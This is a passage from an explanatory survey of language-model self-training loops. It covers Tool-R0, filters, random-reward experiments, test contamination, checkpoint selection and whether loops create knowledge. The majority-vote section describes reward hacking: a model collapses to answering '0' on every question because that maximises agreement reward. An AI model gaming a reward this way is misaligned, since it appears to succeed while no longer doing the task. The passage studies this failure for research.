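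Their experiments used small images rather than text. In each round, a generator produced 50,000 pictures and curation kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, the generator eventually produced almost only aeroplanes. In a second run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. No class was specified in this reward, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so their shares became increasingly unequal. Adding real pictures to every round kept the shares roughly even while the reward still rose.

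Ferbach and colleagues assume the curator's preferences are fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets them change in response to the model's output, and lists drifting preferences as a risk alongside the loss of variety.

### What common rules encode

A format reward gives the model credit for presenting its work in a prescribed way, such as putting the final answer where a program can find it. The rule contains no mathematics, only the conventions of whoever marks the answers. A model that solves a problem but leaves the result in the middle of a paragraph can score higher by learning the convention. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) proposes training on format and length in place of correct answers and describes a correct format as necessary but not sufficient for a correct answer.

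A length limit reflects a judgement about how much work a problem deserves. In the experiments of Pu and colleagues, responses stop at 2,048 tokens, so correct reasoning that needs 3,000 tokens fails just as wrong reasoning does. Developers also choose what counts as a duplicate, such as whether two questions that differ only in their numbers are one training task or two.

Difficulty rules reward the proposer according to how often the solver succeeds, and developers disagree about the best success rate. The table compares the formulas in the Absolute Zero Reasoner, SPICE and Tool-R0, a loop that trains models to use software tools. For each formula, it shows the reward for a task by the number of times the solver succeeds in eight attempts.

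| Successes in eight attempts | Absolute Zero Reasoner | SPICE | Tool-R0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The Absolute Zero Reasoner gives seven times as much reward for a task with one success as for a task with seven, while the other two give the same reward for both. The developer decides which success rates make a task worth practising, even though the solver's success rate itself comes from inside the loop.

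Developers also choose the kinds of task in the loop. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) used pretrained language models as learners to estimate the epiplexity, or learnable structure, of tasks in the style of the Absolute Zero Reasoner. Induction tasks, in which the solver must write the program, contained substantially more learnable structure than deduction or abduction tasks. When the researchers ran the self-play loop, the estimate fluctuated sharply from round to round instead of rising, so the reward formulas had not ensured a growing supply of learnable structure.

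The proposer's prompt can contain many such decisions. Liu and colleagues note that the developers of another loop, which generates questions on a given topic, needed carefully tuned prompts to keep the questions reasonable. To tune a prompt, developers read the proposer's output and change the instructions when they dislike what they see. Even if the finished prompt is only a page long, those judgments affect every task later generated with it.

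### Tool-R0, a loop made mostly of rules

Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) describe Tool-R0 as learning "from zero data". The model learns to answer a request such as "book me a flight to Oslo on Friday" with a structured call to the right tool. Unlike the Absolute Zero Reasoner, the loop has no interpreter to compute the answers. The proposer invents the tools as well as the request, and the reward formulas compare one written call with another without running anything. One round works as follows:

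1. Software draws a specification: one of 32 subject areas, a single request or a short conversation, the number of tools on offer and the number of calls needed.
2. The proposer writes a request, a menu of tools and the correct call.
3. A program checks that the output has the right format, that the tool is on the menu, that the call includes every required argument and that its values appear word for word in the request.
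4. The solver attempts the task eight times, which determines the difficulty reward. It also rates how well the request and the call fit together.
5. After 50 training steps, the proposer writes 10,000 tasks. Software removes near-duplicates and tasks on which the solver's answers do not agree consistently with the proposer's, then balances the rest by subject and difficulty. It keeps 2,000.
6. The solver trains on these from easy to hard, with partial credit for the right tool, argument names and values.

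Keeping 2,000 of 10,000 tasks can move their distribution up to 2.3 bits from what the proposer wrote. Randomly drawing one of 32 equally likely subject areas adds 5 bits per task. The knowledge about tools comes from the list of areas, not the draw. A developer wrote that list, which includes finance, travel, vehicle control and web search, with some idea of what people use tools for. The developers also chose menu sizes "mimicking evaluation benchmarks", so information about the form of the tests reached the training tasks even though no test question did.

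In their main experiments, Acikgoz and colleagues ran three rounds on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model. They then changed one part at a time and averaged the results over five benchmarks.

| Version | Average score | Loss against full version |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.85 | |
| Full Tool-R0 | 47.84 | |
| One network for both roles | 30.42 | 17.42 |
| Proposer not trained | 41.65 | 6.19 |
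| No difficulty reward | 43.54 | 4.30 |
| Difficulty reward with sharp cut-offs | 44.10 | 3.74 |

The individual scores for the full version average 47.29, not the printed 47.84, so each loss may be about half a point too large. Every altered version still beat the starting model by a wide margin. Using a difficulty reward with sharp cut-offs, which gives 1 inside the preferred band and 0 outside it, raised the average by only 0.56 points over using no difficulty reward. That gap is too small to interpret without repeated runs, and Acikgoz and colleagues do not report error margins.

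Training one network for both roles caused by far the largest drop in performance, although the choice to use two networks contains no information about tools. Acikgoz and colleagues think the two rewards pulled the shared weights in conflicting directions. This problem does not apply to all self-play, since the Absolute Zero Reasoner and SPICE both improved with a single network.

Acikgoz and colleagues also report that an explicit subject area, tool count or interaction format was "essential" to stop the proposer from writing the same few tasks repeatedly. No ablation removes any of these, so their contribution is unmeasured. The observation is plausible, since SPADE's designer also became repetitive without its documents, but it weakens the claim that Tool-R0 learns from nothing. If the loop needs a human list of subjects to keep working, it is learning partly from that list.

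### The filter in front of the training pool

Pu and colleagues directly compared the effects of filters and rewards. In some runs they switched off their filter, which checks that a program runs and gives the same output each time, so every parseable proposal entered the training pool. They also varied the references. The solver's reward used either the recorded output or agreement among its attempts, and the proposer's difficulty estimate used either the recorded output or one the proposer had stated itself.

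They ran these versions on Python programs and on a tiny language with 15 operations, in which every valid expression gives exactly one whole number. Both sets of runs started from Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Filter | Solver's reference | Proposer's reference | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Recorded output | Recorded output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
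| On | Agreement | Recorded output | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Agreement | Own stated output | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Recorded output | Recorded output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Recorded output | Own stated output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | Recorded output | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Agreement | Own stated output | 0.007 | 0.18 |

With the filter on, the loop learned even when neither reward used Python's output. In that run, Python only decided which tasks the solver practised on, which was enough to raise accuracy from 0.14 to 0.67. Someone who looked only at the reward formulas would wrongly conclude that the loop was closed.

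Without the filter, the agreement reward led the solver to give the same answer every time. Within about 200 steps, its answers agreed almost perfectly but were almost never correct. The recorded-output reward failed because the pool filled with programs whose output depended on things like random hashing or the display of decimals, so there was often no stable answer to learn.

In their survey, Chen and colleagues summarise the study as showing that collapse is the default when either the filter or the grounding of the reward fails. The results do not support the claim about grounding, because the filtered runs survived with an ungrounded reward. Pu and colleagues overstate their case when they write that no reward is sufficient without the filter. In the tiny language, solvers with the recorded-output reward neither collapsed nor clearly improved. Pu and colleagues explain that the language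 itself rules out ambiguous outputs, as the filter does elsewhere. A reward for matching the right answer presupposes that there is one, so the filter and the grounded reward are less separate than the experiment's design suggests.

Pu and colleagues also report that, paradoxically, without the filter, a solver trained on agreement collapsed faster when its proposer used recorded outputs than when the proposer used its own outputs. They suggest that a grounded proposer writes cleaner tasks, which make it easier to agree on a wrong answer. But in the tiny language, the run with the grounded proposer ended higher, at 0.38 against 0.18, so the effect may not be general.

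In another experiment, the filter let through a fixed share of the programs that failed its test. With the agreement reward, final accuracy on the Python task was 0.67 when 5% of failing programs got through, 0.65 at 20% and 0.004 at 40%. Even at 40%, the average over a broader mix of tests was still slightly above its starting value, so anyone who watched only that average would have missed the collapse. By step 500, accuracy was 0.48 when a 5% leak began after 150 steps of strict filtering, compared with 0.69 when the leak was present from the start. This difference suggests that results vary a good deal between runs.

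A strict filter also has a drawback. Late in the strictest run, only about 0.7% of proposals entered the pool, and selection that strict can move the distribution about 7 bits. Pu and colleagues attribute the low acceptance rate mainly to the rule that tasks must suit the solver's level, rather than to the check on programs. Learning stalled once the solver had exhausted the stored tasks, and they suggest adding outside tasks from time to time.

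### Stopping times, settings and checkpoints

Developers also make a selection outside the training code when they decide when to stop a run. This choice affects the result because many self-play loops improve at first and then decline. R-Zero peaked at round 4 of 15 in the run described earlier. In Tool-R0, the smaller models typically peaked around the third of five rounds, and the main results come from three rounds. Performance can decline even with a correct verifier. Chen and colleagues describe a study of code training in which the reward came from a genuine test of the code, but accuracy still rose and then collapsed within a single run, sometimes almost to zero.

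Developers often save copies of a model during training, called *checkpoints*, and report the one with the best benchmark score. This filters models instead of texts, and the same formula applies. Picking one of 32 checkpoints passes at most log₂ 32 = 5 bits from the benchmark to the final model. Trying each of four learning rates as well raises the limit to 7 bits, which is still too few to give the model the answers to hundreds of questions.

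Developers can still inflate the reported score by choosing the checkpoint that does best on the test. Suppose a run makes no progress, and each of its 32 checkpoints has a 20% chance of solving each problem on a 30-problem test. A typical checkpoint solves 6 problems, but the best of the 32 solves 10.8 on average, by chance. The developer would report about 36% for a model whose true rate is 20%.

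The number of bits passed also limits the average inflation. Suppose N checkpoints have measurement errors E₁ to E_N, each normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ. For any positive λ, the exponential of λ times the largest error is at most the sum of the exponentials for all the errors. Taking averages gives

$$e^{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\max_i E_i]}\;\le\;N e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}
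\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\mathbb{E}[\max_i E_i]\;\le\;\frac{\ln N}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2 ln N)/σ. If b = log₂ N is the number of bits passed, the limit becomes σ√(2b ln 2), or about 1.18σ√b. For 32 checkpoints the limit is 2.6σ. On a 500-question test σ is at most about 2.2 percentage points, so the average inflation cannot exceed about 6 points. The inflation is usually smaller, because neighbouring checkpoints tend to make the same mistakes.

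Repeated use of one test adds up in the same way. Suppose a developer changes a prompt or a reward formula 20 times, keeping each change only if the benchmark score rises. Each decision passes at most one bit, so the process could have ended at any of 2²⁰ different models. The limit is then 5.3σ, or about 12 points on the 500-question test. Readers can't count these decisions if a paper reports only the final design.

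Developers can avoid inflated scores by choosing a checkpoint on one set of questions and reporting its score on another. Yuan and colleagues used separate examples to decide when to stop training, while SPADE's developers chose checkpoints on the same benchmarks they reported. Even with a separate test, if the chosen checkpoint really is better than its neighbours, the benchmark used to choose it contributed to that improvement, although no training step used its questions.

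## The pretrained model as a source

AlphaZero's network started with random weights, but a language model usually enters a self-training loop after training on an enormous amount of human text. Researchers disagree about whether that text counts as outside data, and the answer depends on the starting point they choose. If they start from the base model, the pretrained weights are part of the system, but if they start from random weights, as with AlphaZero, pretraining is probably the largest source of outside data.

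### Two places to start the clock

Yang and colleagues take the base model as the starting point and write that a model which generates its own training examples "no longer depends on external data". *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses a similar convention for a search agent that learns "without training data". Its proposer and solver start from the same pretrained model and receive no human-written questions or answers, although they rely on an external search environment.

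The Kolmogorov bound on a whole loop takes a different form under each convention. Let θ₀ be the weights at the start of the loop, θ_T the weights after T updates, and L everything else that determines the result, such as the training code, the checker and the prompts. Then, for a small constant c,

$$K(\theta_T)\le K(\theta_0)+K(L)+c, \qquad K(\theta_T\mid\theta_0)\le K(L)+c$$

The first bound is measured from random weights and the second from θ₀. For AlphaZero they are almost the same, because a short program and a seed generate θ₀. A language model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and no known short program would produce those weights without the pretraining text. The two bounds can therefore differ by up to 14 gigabytes, far more than any answer key in these loops contains.

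A few loops that work with text or symbols also start from random weights. Minimo learned to prove simple theorems this way, and Cowsik and colleagues' learner improved at predicting text it had never trained on. Both used networks with fewer than 25 million weights, so they cannot show how much a larger loop's gains depend on its base model. Researchers can test this by keeping the base model and removing the information from the reward.

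### Training on random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards, using the same training questions and algorithm each time. The algorithm, GRPO, samples several responses to a question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500. The table shows its gains after 300 steps with each reward.

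| Reward | What earns 1 rather than 0 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The base model's most frequent answer among 64 | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | The base model's most frequent answer, using only questions where it is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the prescribed box | 13.8 |

Rewarding responses by coin flip raised the score almost three-quarters as much as rewarding correct answers did, and more than the format rule did. Other probabilities of reward, down to one in a thousand, also raised the score by 15 to 20 points, though some took longer. When the probability was zero, every response earned the same reward, so the model did not change.

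Only the random reward has no connection with correctness. The incorrect reward carries some information from the answer key, because Shao and colleagues needed the true answers to find the questions on which the vote was wrong. They also suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, and that a response has to reach a clear final answer to match any label.

The gains depended heavily on the base model. Random and incorrect rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo2 models, and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues also tried TTRL, the majority-vote method of Zuo and colleagues, on ten models, and it worked consistently on Qwen models but often failed on the others. The Absolute Zero Reasoner's smaller gain on Llama fits this pattern, although its developers did not run a random-reward control.

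### The habit that training amplified

Shao and colleagues found that, before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model had no interpreter. In one example, it wrote a program to calculate the distance between two points, then wrote the program's output itself, correct to 15 decimal places. Its accuracy was 60.9% on responses with code and 28.0% on those without. After training with random rewards, the share of responses with code rose to about 95%.

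A change of habit can therefore raise the score even if the model learns no new mathematics. To test this, Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python." Its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, about 70% of the gain from training with random rewards. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, and that of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2%, because writing code did not help those models.

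Code use is only part of the explanation. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from responses that contained Python, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the incorrect reward still improved its performance on MATH-500. They suggest that training also reduced unwanted behaviors such as repetition. With ground-truth rewards, the share of responses with code first rose, then fell as the model became more accurate without it, so the model seems to have learned something beyond code use from correct verdicts.

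Shao and colleagues see their results as support for the idea that reinforcement learning, at least at the scale of open research, mostly triggers abilities that the base model already has. Several groups had already proposed this, including Gandhi and co-authors (2025), who studied the reasoning habits that models have before such training.

### How random rewards can have a direction

A random reward should not move the model in any direction on average, because each response is as likely to gain from it as to lose. Shao and colleagues attribute the direction in which the model does move to *clipping*, a safeguard in GRPO that limits how much one batch of responses can change the model.

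The algorithm usually makes several updates on each batch. Let r be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated the batch. With the usual limit of 20%, GRPO ignores any push that would take r further above 1.2 or further below 0.8, but it still applies pushes in the opposite direction. If rewards are random, the average push on r is

$$\begin{cases} +\mu & \text{if } r<0.8\\ 0 & \text{if } 0.8\le r\le 1.2\\ -\mu & \text{if } r>1.2\end{cases}$$

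for some positive μ. Chance moves the token's probability around inside the band, and clipping brings it back if it leaves.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows why clipping favours tokens that are already likely. A token with probability 0.5 has a band from 0.4 to 0.6, and clipping resists movement beyond either edge. For a token with probability 0.85, the band runs from 0.68 to 1.02, but no probability can exceed 1, so the upper edge has no effect. Chance can raise this token's probability to 1 without resistance, whereas clipping pushes it upwards if it falls below 0.68. Each batch starts from the probability the last one produced, so the increases can accumulate from batch to batch. This applies to every token with a probability above 1/1.2, or about 0.83, whether or not it leads to a correct answer.

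When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, accuracy and the use of code no longer rose steadily. Some runs without clipping still improved and others got worse, apparently by chance. The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism open, but in a February 2026 revision they name clipping as the cause. They add that such gains need not reflect improved capability.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation. It finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's responses are. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, the paper argues that the clipping effect is too small to act as a training signal, and that models outside the Qwen family can also gain. On this account, strong models benefit because they produce few wrong responses that could be rewarded by chance.

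### Test questions in the pretraining data

Wu and colleagues suggest that Qwen models also gain so much because their training data included the test questions. They gave models the first 60% of each question and checked whether the models could complete it word for word. For example, when given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of a MATH-500 question about whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then gave the correct answer, 7.

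| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| American Mathematics Competitions | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model could complete many questions from the older tests but none from the two newest. It also answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 questions were in Qwen's pretraining data, probably with solutions. Shao and colleagues' results for AIME 2025 also support this. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on that test, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

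To remove the leak, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps, such as long expressions with fractions and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of each length and tested it on 300 others. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the base model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards brought small, unstable gains that disappeared on the longer problems, and reversed rewards quickly ruined the model's performance.

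Wu and colleagues conclude that leaked questions, not mathematical ability, explain the gains from random rewards. The results on the new problems show that these gains are not general. But the new problems, which are long decimal calculations, also differ in kind from those in MATH-500, and a habit that helps with competition problems may not help with them. Shao and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, which a model that had only memorised the answers could not do.

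Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models do much worse when the test wraps each question in the official chat template, a fixed layout for conversations. Without the template, the base Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores about as high as the trained versions do with it. Much of the training may therefore have taught the model to handle an unfamiliar layout, which would explain part of the reported gain.

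*Checking the Checkers* considers the dispute unresolved because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings. None of the explanations depends on the random reward containing information about the right answers. On MATH-500, correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than rewards assigned by coin flip. A developer who attributes the whole gain to a verifier would be overstating the verifier's effect, unless a random-reward run on the same model shows little gain.

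### The same loop at different stages of pretraining

If the prior matters this much, the same loop should give different results when started from different points in pretraining. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probe with Participation Trophies* using OLMo-2, an open model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. They trained each checkpoint for 500 steps on newly generated arithmetic word problems, once with correct rewards and once with random ones.

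A checkpoint from early pretraining, after 34 billion tokens, gained less than one point from either correct or random rewards. By the end of pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens, the model still solved only 2.5% of the problems before the loop, but correct rewards raised its accuracy by 79.5 points on average, while random rewards added 4.3. The verifier and the training algorithm were the same, so the extra pretraining must have made the difference. The starting score was a poor predictor of the gain. Two other checkpoints both began at 3.5%, but their best runs with correct rewards reached 8.5% and 55%.

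The response to random rewards changed when OLMo-2 entered *mid-training*, a later stage with a smaller, curated mixture of text. After 5 billion tokens of this mixture, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, from 13.5%. Four of the eight runs accounted for most of this gain, ending between 59.0% and 77.5%. The average change varied erratically across twelve mid-training checkpoints, from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and exceeded 10 points at only three of them. This inconsistency may help explain why Shao and colleagues saw no comparable benefit in OLMo-2, though they also used different questions.

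Mao and colleagues argue that leaked test questions cannot fully explain gains on newly generated problems. That is a good objection if contamination means only leaked questions, but the mid-training mixture includes material focused on particular tasks, so the model may have been trained on very similar problems.

They also tested the claim that random rewards help strong models because those models write better responses. They trained the last checkpoint before mid-training and the first one after it began on identical responses with identical random rewards. With responses from the earlier checkpoint, the later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. With responses from the later checkpoint, the later one gained 13.7 and the earlier one gained 2.9.

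The first of those comparisons is weaker than it looks. The later checkpoint's best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, which accounts for about 4.2 points of the 4.5-point average gain across 16 runs. The other 15 runs gained only about 0.4 points on average. No single run can account for the difference in the second comparison, so it better supports the view that the learner itself matters.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. They then trained a mid-training checkpoint on these prompts with random rewards. The checkpoint scored 20.5% on real problems before this training and 68.5% after the best run. When the whole prompt was random tokens, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Each condition had 32 runs, so picking the best run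 cannot explain the gap.

In that experiment, neither the training questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics. Only the instruction identified the task, and everything else the model used to solve the problems came from pretraining. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement could be shallow. For example, the model may have become more reliable at producing answers it could already find.

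The proof that a random reward carries no information about correctness covers only training, and it requires every decision during training, including when to stop, to be independent of the answer key. A developer who keeps only the run with the best test score is using the key to select that run. Reporting the average gain across runs avoids this problem, and the average is usually much smaller than the best run's gain.

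### R-Zero and its answer key

A loop that grades itself uses the pretrained model as both its starting point and its verifier. Of the loops described so far, R-Zero does this most fully, because its proposer and solver both come from one base model. In each round, the proposer tries to write questions on which half of the solver's answers match the majority vote, and the solver then trains to match that vote. Scores rose on all four base models in the comparison with SPICE, even though the estimated share of correct labels falls from 79% to 63% during training.

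A solver can still improve by training on a key with so many errors. Suppose exactly half of its answers match the vote on every question. When the vote is right, the solver is right half the time. When the vote is wrong, the solver is right at most half the time, because the correct answer can be no more frequent than the winning one. Its overall accuracy is therefore at most 50%, whereas a solver that learned the key perfectly would score 79% on the early questions and 63% on the later ones.

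The fall in label accuracy therefore may not by itself explain why R-Zero declined after round 4 in the run by Wang and colleagues, though it does reduce the possible benefit from at least 29 points to as little as 13. The wrong labels are also the solver's most common mistakes rather than random ones. If many of them come from the same misunderstanding, training on them could spread that misunderstanding to questions the solver used to get right.

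### From early gains to collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat and co-authors (2025) also used models' self-consistency as the training reward, and reported that it led to early gains followed by collapse.

At first, training on majority votes raises accuracy if the model already favours the correct answer to most questions. Suppose each question has one correct answer and one tempting wrong answer, and the model gives the correct one 60% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. Its accuracy before training is 56%. A vote among 64 responses is right about 95% of the time on the first group and 5% on the second, so accuracy rises to 77% once the model has learned the vote's answers. Further rounds can raise it only to 80%, because by then the model always gives the answer it originally favoured.

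The result depends on how many questions the model mostly gets right. If that is only two-fifths of them, the same procedure lowers accuracy from 48% to 41%. This calculation treats each question separately, whereas a real model can apply what it learns from one question to others. That may be why Zuo and colleagues saw a small model's accuracy end well above that of its original majority vote.

The second phase begins when the model can earn more reward by giving consistent answers than by solving the problem. A model that answers "0" to every question always agrees with itself and earns the maximum reward. This habit could start on very hard questions, where the model's answers may scatter so widely that a few matching ones win the vote. On any question that the model can usually answer, "0" would lose.

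For example, suppose that 5% of responses end in "0" whatever the question, and that no other answer to a hard question appears more than twice among 64 responses. Then "0" appears at least three times, and so wins outright, in 63% of votes. If the resulting rewards raise its share to 10%, it wins 96% of the time. The bias toward "0" can then spread to easier questions, because the same weights produce all the answers. Rewarding the proposer more for difficult questions could speed this up.

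This happened in the unfiltered runs where Pu and colleagues rewarded agreement. Many of the questions had no stable answer, so an arbitrary answer had a good chance of winning.

Several loops from 2026 avoided collapse. The agreement reward of Pu and colleagues worked well behind a strict filter, and J-Zero kept improving throughout its run. *Dr. Zero* reports that its proposer and solver keep improving each other. These results count against the claim that any loop with a self-generated reward must fail. But each loop also used Python as a filter, an imported reward model or an external search environment, none of which a bare majority vote has, so the results don't show that agreement alone can sustain improvement.

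### Closed and externally checked loops on the same task

Comparisons between published loops are difficult because the loops differ in so many ways. Zenil and colleagues ran a small experiment in which only the source of new evidence changed. They generated 11,250 rules that each produce a sequence of zeros and ones, such as repeating patterns, and chose 48 of them as targets. A program saw the first eight bits of a target's sequence and looked for rules that fitted. It then received one more bit in each of 14 cycles, in one of three ways:

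- In the *closed* loop, the program's currently preferred rule supplied the next bit.
- In the *random* loop, the true rule supplied the bit at a randomly chosen position.
- In the *active* loop, the program asked for the position about which its leading candidates were most uncertain, and the true rule supplied that bit.

After the last cycle, Zenil and colleagues tested how well the program predicted 64 further bits and whether it had found a rule that predicted them all.

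| Loop | Bits predicted correctly | Targets recovered | Average cycles to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 53.8% | 1 of 48 | 14.69 |
| Random | 99.0% | 42 of 48 | 7.25 |
| Active | 100% | 48 of 48 | 5.04 |

The averages count a target that the program never recovered as taking 15 cycles. In all three loops, the preferred rule fitted every bit that the program had accepted, so nothing inside the closed loop would have revealed that it predicted new bits hardly better than chance.

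The number of possible rules explains much of the result. If all 11,250 were equally likely, identifying one would take about 13.5 bits of information. The first eight bits of a sequence can supply at most 8 of those, and fourteen bits from the true rule can easily supply the rest. Bits from the program's own guess add nothing, because the program derives them from information it already has.

Zenil and colleagues advocate systems that search for explicit rules and programs, and they tested that kind of system here. The experiment provides good evidence for outside checks but little about whether their approach beats a neural network, since the closed loop also chose among explicit rules and still failed. The experiment also didn't include a language model in any of the loops.

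That absence affects how far the result applies to loops such as R-Zero. The program started with eight bits of evidence and a list of candidates, so a closed loop had almost nothing to draw out. A pretrained language model can already get many things right most of the time, though not reliably, so self-training can raise its scores before the lack of outside evidence starts to limit them.

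## What counts as creating knowledge

When a self-training loop raises a model's test scores, researchers often disagree about whether the model has gained knowledge. Part of the disagreement is about words, because "the model gained knowledge" can mean at least four things:

- *The model carries more information about the world.* It can now give the melting point of gallium, for example, and nothing in its earlier weights determined that number.
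- *The model can state what its weights already implied.* It could already multiply step by step, and now gives the product at once.
- *The model can solve problems that were out of reach.* Before training, it would not have solved them in any feasible number of attempts.
- *The model has found something new to people.* It has produced a proof or a chess plan, say, that nobody knew.

A model can meet one of these descriptions without meeting the others. For example, a model that memorises a telephone directory carries more information about the world, but the directory's publisher learns nothing from the model.

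### Information about the world

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) state in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that a model which evaluates and refines its own output without external feedback cannot create information it does not already contain. This follows from the data-processing inequality if everything outside the model counts as external.

Higher scores therefore do not show that a loop has added facts. A better test would be to change a fact in the loop's documents, such as the melting point of gallium from 30 °C to 45 °C. If the trained model then answered 45 °C, the number must have come from the documents. If it still answered 30 °C, pretraining would be the more likely source.

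Huang and colleagues ask why self-improvement should help if it adds no information. Philosophers have long asked a similar question about logic.

### The scandal of deduction

On one standard account, the information in a statement is the set of possibilities it rules out. The conclusion of a valid argument rules out only possibilities that the premises already rule out, so it adds no information. By this measure, someone who knows the axioms of arithmetic learns nothing from the proof of a difficult theorem. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction" in *Logic, Language-Games and Information* (1973).

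Hintikka responded by separating two kinds of information. *Depth information* takes every logical consequence into account, so deduction cannot increase it. *Surface information* also gives weight to contradictory possibilities that have not yet been recognized as such, and it rises when a proof exposes one of these contradictions. Hintikka developed the idea for first-order logic, which can express "every" and "some". In this logic, a mechanical search will eventually expose any hidden contradiction, but no procedure can always tell whether one exists.

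Marcello D'Agostino and Luciano Floridi objected in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (2009) that this means deductions in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", provide no information. Yet a puzzle about 100 true-or-false statements has 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of true and false, and nobody knows a fast method that solves every such puzzle.

D'Agostino and Floridi distinguish the information a reasoner actually holds from *virtual information*, which the reasoner assumes for the sake of argument. Deriving B from "A or B" and "not A" requires no virtual information. But to derive C from "A or B", "if A then C" and "if B then C", a reasoner can suppose that A is true and derive C, then suppose that A is false, derive B, and derive C from that. The premises contain neither supposition. D'Agostino and Floridi rank deductions by how deeply a reasoner has to nest such suppositions.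 Deductions that need none are uninformative, and for any fixed depth, a reasonably fast procedure can determine whether a conclusion is derivable.

In this precise sense, a loop can add something without adding facts. A model that learns to predict what a program prints has, like the reasoner, worked out consequences that took a lot of computation to reach. But the comparison is limited, because a model's weights are not a consistent set of premises. The small model that Chauhan and colleagues trained rounded 54.5 to 55 in some responses and to 54 in others, so its weights "implied" both answers. To say what a model's weights imply, we have to specify how to get an answer from them, such as by a majority vote among 64 responses.

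### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues start from the observation that language models are often better at judging a response than at writing a correct one. In the procedure they call *sharpening*, the model serves as its own verifier, and training moves most of the probability onto the responses it rates highly.

Suppose a model can multiply reliably but proposes the right factors of 1,022,117 only once in 50 attempts. It can find them by making about 50 attempts and checking each one by multiplication. After sharpening, it might give them on the first attempt, because the search was already done during training, without any outside information about the number.

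Huang and colleagues analyse two ways of doing this. Fine-tuning on selected responses is as sample-efficient as possible in the worst case, provided the base model has enough *coverage*, which roughly means that good responses appear often enough in its samples. Methods based on reinforcement learning can do better by exploring during training, which can remove the need for coverage.

These results concern responses that the model rates highly, which may be incorrect. Python rounds 54.5 to 54, so if a model rates 55 above 54, sharpening will make it give the wrong answer more often.

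### Learnable information and outside sources

In their position paper *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu and colleagues accept that a loop cannot create Shannon information from a fixed source. They argue that a loop can still turn what looks like noise to the model into structure that it can learn, and they measure that structure by its epiplexity. In their view, a loop goes on improving only if the learnable information in its self-made data keeps rising. They set three requirements:

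- *Asymmetry.* Setting and checking a task should be easier than solving it, so that a weak proposer and verifier can train a stronger solver. The solver's gains must then flow back to the other two roles.
- *Growing capacity.* The model needs more parameters or longer reasoning as the material gets richer.
- *Information seeking.* A loop with no data, or with a fixed dataset, eventually runs out. The proposer should therefore look for outside material that bears on the solver's current failures.

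The outside material doesn't have to become training text. The proposer can read a document and write tasks about it, as in SPICE. But Liu and colleagues want the proposer to choose its documents instead of drawing them from a fixed collection.

Liu and colleagues tested part of this with the code of the Absolute Zero Reasoner. In one experiment, three proposer models wrote programming tasks, and solver models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters trained on them. Stronger proposers wrote tasks with higher epiplexity. The epiplexity estimate rose and then fell as the solvers got larger. Liu and colleagues think the largest solvers memorised the tasks instead of learning their patterns. Those solvers may also have had less to learn, since larger pretrained models usually already know more about Python.

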